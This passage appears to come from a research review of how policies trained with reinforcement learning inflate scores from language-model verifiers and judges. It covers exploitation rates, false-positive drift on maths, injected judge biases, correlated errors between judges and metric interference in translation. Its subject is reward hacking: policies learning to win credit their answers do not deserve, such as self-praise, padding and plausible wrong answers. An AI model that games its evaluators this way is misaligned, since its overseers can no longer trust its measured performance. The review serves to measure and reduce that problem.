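To measure inflation, researchers need to score the same answers from the starting model and the trained policy with both the training verifier and a different evaluation verifier. The Meta study, Binary RAR and the retraining by Luo and colleagues each report both models' scores from the evaluation verifier, but not from the training verifier. These results show that a gain remains under the evaluation verifier, but not how much larger it was under the training verifier.

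Amatya and colleagues came closest to testing this for factuality training. They scored every method's answers with every method's reward and with VeriScore, but their policies had improved too little for inflation to show up. The Meta reward scored its own policy's answers higher than the other methods' answers, but only because the others failed its formatting check. The reward from FLAME, another early method, scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of FLAME's own policy.

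Outside factuality training, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the same policies with both a training verifier and a reference panel, using lists of grading criteria. Lumer and colleagues also rescored their results with a different verifier, but those results were for rewritten instructions and covered only 12 tasks.

Producing the missing scores for the Meta study would take about five hours. Its six benchmarks contain about 1,770 questions, so the starting model and the final policy gave roughly 3,540 answers in total. The fast VeriScore checks each answer in under five seconds on the researchers' hardware, and they have released its code.

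If the fast version then measured a gain of 35 points and the original measured 23, some of the 12-point difference could still arise because one version is more accurate, since a more accurate verifier records more of a real gain. Even if the two gains matched, errors common to both versions could have inflated them equally.

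## How large does the gap grow in controlled experiments?

In controlled runs, stronger judges rejected from about a fifth up to three quarters of the credit a policy had newly earned from its training verifier. In the best runs, the share did not grow. Researchers got these figures by scoring the same answers with the training verifier and a stronger reference throughout training, a comparison missing from factuality work. The cleanest measurements come from school mathematics and from medical and science answers graded against lists of criteria, and none of them tests a claim verifier.

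The same mechanism should operate in factuality training, because in each case a fixed language model gives yes-or-no verdicts, GRPO turns them into rewards, and the policy can drift towards whatever the model wrongly accepts. The size of the gap carries over less well. A claim verifier compares each claim with retrieved evidence, while the mathematics judges had nothing to compare an answer with, which probably made them more likely to accept wrong answers. Lists of criteria also reward an answer mainly for what it includes, whereas factual precision rewards leaving out doubtful claims.

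### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

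A simple formula fits the gold score when the proxy just picks the best of several answers:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, α is the rate of real improvement at the start, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point removes all the improvement. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the last d in the formula, and the decline is more gradual. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which many factuality methods also use, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

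*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) came closer to factuality, as one of its three tasks was the one Roit and colleagues had used, in which an entailment classifier rewards summaries that follow from their source. The team trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, differing only in random seeds. On ordinary test data, the largest factual-consistency models were almost equally accurate, at about 91%. Such similar scores were poor evidence that reward models would still agree after a policy was trained. On a summarisation task based on human preferences, the reward models' rankings of a policy's answers agreed less after the policy was trained than before, especially if the reward models had been pretrained with different seeds.

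Averaging five reward models helped on the two preference tasks but made little difference for factual consistency. All five rewarded the same shortcut of writing shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues also found an early case of circular evaluation. On the preference tasks, an evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a general-purpose model that had never seen the data.

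### One weak verifier, one strong verifier and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI made the most detailed measurement with present-day judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, pairing medical or science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the training verifier. Each question had its own criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, graded the same answers as the verifier using the same criteria and grading instructions, so any difference in scores comes from the graders.

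Before training, GPT-4o-mini was already the more lenient verifier. By the panel's majority verdict, it wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, compared with about 5% in each field for GPT-OSS-120B.

To follow what happened next, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected:

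exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The result with the weak verifier also held for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

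The exploitation rate divides by newly accepted criteria rather than by criteria the answer fails, so it is not a false-positive rate. It can also rise without any drift. Suppose 39 of 100 newly accepted criteria are accepted wrongly at the first check, and later the wrong acceptances stay at 39 while the genuine ones fall from 61 to 21. The rate rises from 39% to 65% (39/60) only because the policy is making fewer real improvements.

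The reward curves help rule out that harmless reading. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to about 38% by step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and then levelled off. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising in both runs, so undeserved credit was growing. The early gains were still real and mostly lasted.

As an outside check, the researchers ran the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by physicians, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. With the weak training verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (a quarter, according to the paper's text). With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

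The panel is a better reference than GPT-4o-mini, but it is imperfect. Against labels from medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members. Some of the 15–28% that the panel rejected under the strong verifier may therefore reflect disagreement between equally good graders, although requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes this less likely. The experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models rather than the trained policies, so the check could miss a weakness in the panel that only training exposes.

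### The same mistakes, only more of them

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that the training verifier newly credited and the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each verdict was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 35%, the verifier inferred something that the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea, or only the right topic, instead of the specific point.

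This mixture hardly changed during training. It was also nearly the same for both verifiers, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes. So the policy seems to have produced more of every kind of error the verifier tended to miss, rather than exploiting one in particular.

This finding probably transfers to claim verification better than any other in the study. The human check of VeriFastScore found similar wrong acceptances.

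### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Panel grading is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy itself. Their measure, the self-internalisation gap, compares how the policy writes when it is given the criteria and when it is not.

At each checkpoint, they put the criteria into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the policy assigned to those answers, first with the criteria in its instructions and then with the question alone. The gap is the average without the criteria minus the average with them. For example, if the averages are −1.3 without the criteria and −0.9 with them, the gap is −0.4. A gap near zero means that the policy would write much the same answer without being given the graders' criteria.

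In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving midway through training, at about the same time as the panel's score. GPT-4o-mini's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it could not be used to decide when to stop early. Using the gap for this had a modest practical benefit here. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, the panel's score was at most 0.13% below its best at the checkpoint with the best gap, and 0.45 to 1.81% below its best at the checkpoint with GPT-4o-mini's highest score.

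The measure relies on a list of what a good answer contains. When the researchers gave the policy that list, its answers scored far higher with the panel than any answer it wrote without it. A request for a biography comes with no such list, and telling a policy to state only supported claims would not supply the missing facts. It is therefore unclear whether the measure would work for factuality training.

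### Meeting more criteria with more false claims

Strong verification kept the two sets of grades close together, but the answers did not improve by every standard. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare the starting model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 86% of questions when they were given the criteria, but preferred the starting model on 78% when they were not.

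| Rating without criteria (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The criteria explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was for including something in the answer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones.

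The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. The rating scale was based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so an answer almost three times as long can lose points even if each claim is as reliable as before. In the researchers' own analysis, answers that met more criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A factual precision score might therefore have shown no decline, although readers would have seen more false statements in each answer.

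### Longer training and a falling gold score

The panel's score mostly levelled off in the Scale AI runs, but in *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score fell well below its peak. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded it every 20 steps with both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All reported scores are for test questions held out of training.

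On the hardest HealthBench questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The disagreements were almost all in one direction. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected between 41 and 44% of all criteria, while the reverse happened for no more than 3%. If Claude's verdicts are right, then on both benchmarks GPT-4o-mini was by then accepting about 80% of the criteria that the answers failed.

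The ResearchQA collapse had a visible cause. Late in training, every answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Anyone reading a few of them would have noticed the problem, even without a second judge. The collapse is therefore a weaker guide to factuality training, where errors are more likely to be half-true claims that look normal.

Yang and colleagues propose slowing the decline by leaving a random 30 to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single shortcut is rewarded every time. On ResearchQA, dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. On HealthBench, the score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Peak scores changed much less, so the method mostly helps developers who train for too long. Stopping the ordinary ResearchQA run at its peak would have preserved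 about 10 points more than dropping criteria did, but finding the peak requires a judge the policy isn't training on. Almost all of these results come from a single run per setting.

### Mathematics, where the right answer is known

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts with the answer key for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Such a key is very rarely wrong, which makes it a more reliable reference than a panel. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was right. The experiment covered 12 policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs each.

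The table shows half of the pairs. It gives accuracy and acceptance on 200 problems the policies had not trained on, before training and after 150 steps. The false-positive rates come from answers sampled before training and during steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | True accuracy | Judge accepts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
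| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

These results measure false-positive drift directly. In the last row, a developer who relied on the judge would have reported a 12-point gain even though the policy solved no more problems than before. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value in any of the 12 pairs, and a rise of that size is about what chance would produce with 200 problems.

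To test whether these small policies could still improve, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points on 500 problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge was the obstacle for this policy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its failure to improve under the judges can't be attributed to them. Its steep drops in accuracy under the judges can be, because its accuracy ended at 32%, almost where it began, when the true answers were the reward.

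Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary, fluently written solutions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution that added the 5, 8 and 28 pictures drawn by three children and got 31 instead of 41. Some of the wrong answers that fooled the two larger Qwen judges also fooled a Llama judge that had played no part in their training.

The false-positive rate tended to rise less when the judge was more accurate before training. Wang measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and expressed the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible. With the 7B Qwen judge and the 0.5B policy, AUC was 0.89 and the rise was 37% of the maximum. With the 1.5B Qwen judge, AUC was 0.74 and the rise was 98% of the maximum. Across all 12 pairs, the correlation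 between AUC and this share was −0.69, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

AUC predicted the final false-positive rate only roughly. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge both had an AUC of 0.84 on the smaller policy's answers, but their false-positive rates rose by 82% and 67% of the maximum possible increase. AUC also did not reliably predict how soon the rise would begin. The judge's lead over the policy predicted the final level less well than AUC did (a correlation of −0.30), but 12 pairs were too few to tell whether this lead or the judge's accuracy alone matters more.

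These conditions favour hacking, because the judges were small, gave verdicts without reasoning and had no answer key, and the training did not penalise drift. A language-model judge can do much better. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment in which one policy trained against various flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer. One flawed verifier gave the policy a final score of 0.940, although its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. With a language-model judge, the policy's true score rose to 0.865, close to the 0.871 it reached with the exact reward, and the judge overstated the result by only 0.036.

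### Why the gap opens early, late or not at all

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a testbed called CHERRL, in which the researchers add a known bias. One judge grades the answer normally, and another adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a specific irrelevant feature. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus.

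They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, with four features on each of two tasks. Hacking appeared in six of them. The table gives the step at which hacking began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means good answers contained the feature more often than poor ones.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 1.02 | step 68 |
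| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | step 116 |
| A fixed format | Following instructions | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Praise for its own answer | Health questions | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Praise for its own answer | Following instructions | 0.53 | step 478 |

The policy quickly adopted features that already accompanied good answers, presumably because training reinforced them along with the answers. It took several times as long to adopt features found mainly in poor answers. The researchers suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. This explanation fits Gupta and Joshi's argument about rare triggers. If claim verifiers behave similarly, the first biases to worry about are those towards wording already common in accurate answers.

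The damage also varied. On HealthBench, training with the normal judge alone raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Policies that learned to collect a bonus for particular words or blessing phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, so they kept a little of the improvement. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, well below the untrained model.

Training can help or harm depending on how common the accepted errors are at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* simulates a very simple policy that gives correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier accepts ("hacked" answers), and other wrong answers. With an initial hacked share of 0.5, correctness fell throughout training even as the verifier's reward grew. With a share of 0.3, correctness rose and then fell. With 0.1, correctness and reward improved together.

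Those thresholds are specific to the simulation, but a developer can estimate the corresponding share for a claim verifier before training by having people check a sample of the claims it accepts. Based on Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, the share would be about 3%. Starting that low should make harmful drift less likely, at least on answers like the ones they checked.

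## Is a different verifier independent enough?

A second verifier catches some of the errors that a policy has learned from the first, but usually fewer than you would expect from a different model. On ordinary answers, one leading model can repeat more than half of another's mistakes. In Zhou's experiments, judges from other model families accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained, even though they weren't used in the training. Retrieved documents may weaken this effect in claim verification, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

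### What two verifiers can share

Changing the judging model doesn't change the search results or the definition of a claim, so errors from either can remain. Different models can also make the same mistakes, because they were trained on many of the same web pages and may all tend to accept a fluent, plausible statement when the evidence is vague.

The scoring rules can matter as much as the model. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims through a fact-checking system, first using small document stores where the evidence was easy to find. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false. The judging model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 and gave a firm verdict on the other 18, which the system's validation rules overturned. When ten models from eight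 families judged identical evidence, the rules overturned some of their verdicts too.

Shared instructions may have a similar effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three language models judged 84 cases that a different kind of judge, a decision model, had got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 would have been expected. One possible explanation is that the written criterion pointed clearly to one answer and the human label departed from it, so any model that followed the text would make the same "error".

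### How often do two models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time; picking among the wrong options at random would have given 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

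More recent judges show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that accuracy and correlation, when one judge is wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong on the same pair of responses. If their errors were independent, the chance would be about 8%.

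Faulty labels could explain part of this. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, judges with independent errors and the same measured accuracy would still show a correlation of about 0.43. The true overlap between leading models' errors may therefore be smaller than it looks.

The overlap was much weaker between leading models and small open-weight ones, where the average correlation was 0.07. The consequences depend on which model did the training:

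| Model that made the error | Model that checks it | Chance that the checker repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Leading model from another company | about 60% |
| Leading model | Small open-weight model | about 43% |
| Small open-weight model | Leading model | about 14% |

These percentages follow from the accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues report. The small model in the second row repeats many errors mainly because it is often wrong anyway. The last row is encouraging for developers who train with a cheap verifier and can afford a strong one for evaluation. But the figures describe preference judgements of existing responses, not judgements of claims from a policy that has adapted to its verifier.

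For claim verification, the closest measurement comes from textual entailment, the task of the classifier that Roit and colleagues used as a reward. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 such items to nine models from seven families. The usual way to express their overlap is an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many similar judges one added, the number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The labels came from 100 annotators per item, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these shared errors are again debatable.

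By the same formula, the three leading judges in the Hossain study are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The Scale AI panel also had one model from each of three companies, so its unanimous rejections may be weaker evidence than three independent votes would be.

A large panel can do worse than its best member when the errors are factual misconceptions. On questions about Colombian law, models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

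An outside judge can still favour a policy that is similar to it, particularly one from the same model family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

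### Metric interference in machine translation

Translation researchers encountered circular evaluation earlier because they have long had several automatic metrics and regular human rankings to compare them with. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem metric interference and defines it as using the same or related metrics to tune and evaluate a model. Interference is direct when the metric picks the model's final outputs, and indirect when it shapes the model through training or data selection.

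Their main experiment tests direct interference. A translation model, Tower-v2-7B, generated 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence. The researchers then used a metric to choose one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that scores best when the other candidates serve as reference translations. They compared the results with ordinary decoding, in which the model generates a single translation.

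| Evaluation metric | Ordinary decoding | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

COMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi are neural networks that estimate translation quality, while chrF and BLEU count characters or words that match a reference translation. Choosing translations by their COMET score raised that score by 1.16 points. Normally, a gain of that size would mean that people preferred the new system more than 90% of the time. CometKiwi, which had no part in the choice, also rose, but chrF fell by 3.5 points. A researcher would therefore have reported an improvement if the independent check was CometKiwi and a decline if it was chrF.

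The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase can share few characters with the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at individual sentences. When they compared a larger model with a smaller one, neither tuned on a metric, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When they used COMET to choose the translations, the two metrics agreed on about 63%, and about a third of sentences improved on COMET while getting worse on chrF. Choosing by BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF similarly but less strongly. COMET and BLEURT scores correlate at 0.75 on individual sentences, so exploiting one metric partly exploits the other.

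Human scores helped show which metric was misleading. The researchers used human ratings from WMT24, an annual translation competition, to compare two systems with the same four competitors. One was a larger Tower model that had used COMET to choose its translations, and the other was GPT-4, which had not. For the Tower model, differences in COMET scores were inflated relative to differences in human scores. The automatic metrics had also ranked the model first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges had not. The following year's organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that choose translations this way, and said that human evaluation would replace it.

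Indirect interference was milder. Pombal and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples that different metrics had picked from a pool of 10 million. Metrics tended to give higher scores to the model trained on data picked by themselves or a closely related metric, but most metrics, including chrF and BLEU, scored filtering above random selection. Factuality training has shown a similar pattern so far, in that the gain looks real but its size depends on the evaluator. Reinforcement learning also acts through training, but it applies the metric thousands of times, so it may fall between the two cases.

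### Can other metrics correct the inflated one?

MintAdjust, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, needs no new human ratings. It collects translations from a model that no metric has influenced and scores them with COMET and several other metrics. A random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, then learns to predict the COMET score from the other scores. For the affected model, the predicted score replaces the actual COMET score. If the COMET score is unusually high but the other scores are not, the prediction removes most of the excess.

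On WMT24, the researchers measured how closely each metric's comparisons of systems matched human comparisons, where 1 is a perfect match. Over all pairs that included the affected Tower model, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET scored 0.8277. Over the pairs with the best systems, MintAdjust scored 0.685, against 0.678 for COMET and about 0.65 for the other neural metrics. The correction helped slightly, and switching to a single other metric did not help. In a later comparison, MintAdjust reached 0.866 when it used only metrics that compare with a reference translation and learned from all the other systems. That score is probably optimistic, because it was the best of many variants on the same test data.

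A factuality version would train a predictor on several claim verifiers' scores for answers from untrained models, then use it to predict the training verifier's score for the trained policy. This could remove errors specific to the training verifier, but not errors shared by all the verifiers. It might also remove a real improvement that only the training verifier could detect.

### Wrong answers that convince other judges

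The translation results are about choosing among finished outputs, whereas Zhou trained policies directly on a judge's verdicts and then tested whether judges from other model families noticed the errors. Qwen3 models answered grade-school maths problems, judged their own answers without seeing the solution, and learned through DPO to prefer the answers they had accepted. The models had to reply in a short format without working through the problem first, which kept accuracy low.

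For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The table shows how often judges accepted the model's wrong answers before and after one round of training. Only the first judge influenced the training.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
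| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Scores from the Llama judge rose the least, by 9 points compared with 26 for the training judge. A developer who switched to Llama would therefore have removed much, but not all, of the inflation. Switching to Gemma would have removed much less.

The policy's wrong answers became shorter on average and looked clean, but they contained arithmetic errors. The policy had not found a trick of wording. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same algorithm and data, the judge's scores did not inflate.

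When Gemma was both policy and judge, three of five training runs showed clear inflation and two showed none. A Qwen judge that had taken no part in training also accepted more wrong answers in the inflated runs Zhou rechecked, but its rate of accepting them stayed flat in the one rechecked run that showed no inflation.

### Why requiring agreement does not remove a shared error

The unanimous panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in that run, and 65% on average over three runs. It did barely better than Llama alone. It had also become almost useless for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, since it accepted only about 64% of the correct answers.

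Suppose three judges each accept 10% of clumsy errors and 90% of convincing ones, and half of a policy's errors are convincing. Each judge then accepts half of all the errors. If their verdicts were independent across all errors, all three would accept an error only 12.5% of the time. If the verdicts are independent only within each type of error, the figure is 36.5%, because each judge is likely to accept the convincing ones. If training makes every error convincing, all three accept 73% of errors.

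Zhou proves more generally that making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower a panel's false-positive rate, provided that each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when the answer is more plausible and that the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. This holds for unanimous votes, majority votes and any other rule in which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. The proof depends on the judges responding to the same kind of plausibility, so the result may not hold if a judge checks something else, such as a calculation or a document.

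In the experiment, the panel failed mostly because the judges accepted wrong answers at high rates, and only partly because their individual verdicts were correlated. All three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their verdicts had been independent at the same acceptance rates. A low measured correlation between two verifiers is therefore not enough to make a panel safe.

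Training on the panel did not solve the problem either. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Adding verifiers to the reward can therefore make the verifiers kept for evaluation less independent.

### A judge that answers first

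The remedy that worked was to make the judge give its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it first had to write its result after "My answer:", it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. This test used 128 problems, but the rate was almost the same on the full set of 1,319 when the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer.

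A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The method needs a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, it reduced the inflation for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

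In claim verification, a judge could read the evidence and answer "When did Talvik win the medal?" before it sees the policy's date. This suits names, dates and numbers, but a claim like "she described two new species of alpine moss" is harder to turn into a question with one short answer. If the judge had no evidence to read, answering first would also be a weaker safeguard than it is in maths, because two models often share a false belief but are unlikely to make the same random slip in arithmetic.

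### Does retrieved evidence break the shared error?

Unlike Zhou's judges, a claim verifier can check documents, which the policy cannot change by writing more persuasively. If a list of winners gives 1984 for Talvik's medal, a careful verifier should reject 1974 however natural it sounds. The shared preference for plausible text should therefore matter less when the evidence is explicit than when it covers only half of a claim.

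Zhou ran one factual test, on TruthfulQA, and found no inflation. The judge's score was 4.1 points below the true accuracy. But the policy was right on 89% of the questions, so the judge could not have inflated the score by more than 11 points. The lack of inflation may be due more to the policy's high accuracy than to the questions being factual.

Evidence also helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges whether a response matched the supplied reference. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering did much better than the version that did not. The problem almost disappeared when the false reference matched the answer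 the judge would have given on its own.

Those judges mostly rejected responses that matched a reference they disbelieved. Accepting a familiar falsehood that the document contradicts is more dangerous for factuality training, but it seems to have been less common. GPT-5's good result may not hold for every strong model, since *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was especially sensitive to conflicts between its own knowledge and the supplied text.

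Models can make the opposite mistake and accept bad evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews research that found agents often adopt corrupted tool outputs. Two verifiers that accept the same incorrect web page will reach the same wrong verdict.

Retrieval is itself a large source of error. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that replacing retrieved passages with the correct ones raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On one set of climate claims, language models did better with no evidence than with passages from a keyword search. Pavlíček and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when their system searched full collections instead of small selected stores. On Wikipedia, the loss was on claims that should have been labelled "not enough information". Loosely related passages may have led the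 judge to give a firm verdict.

Other systems fail mainly by being too strict. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, examined 150 errors. In 36% of them, the search had missed the supporting passage. In another 55%, the verifier had the right passage but rejected the claim over a small detail. A policy trained on such a verifier might learn to prefer facts that are easy to find, and another verifier with the same search engine would reward the same preference. Changing the evidence source may therefore add more independence than changing the judging model.

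### Verifiers that disagree can still share a bias

Two factuality verifiers can look independent because they disagree about many individual claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five verifiers on 14 datasets of human-labelled claims. They gave each verifier the relevant document, so none had to retrieve evidence. The two best, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck (a specialised 7-billion-parameter model), had nearly equal balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims. But on 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged as unsupported.

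Some of this disagreement arises because some verifiers are stricter than others. On expert-written questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck showed almost the reverse. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, while two other verifiers overestimated it. A trained policy may therefore score lower on a second verifier simply because that verifier is stricter.

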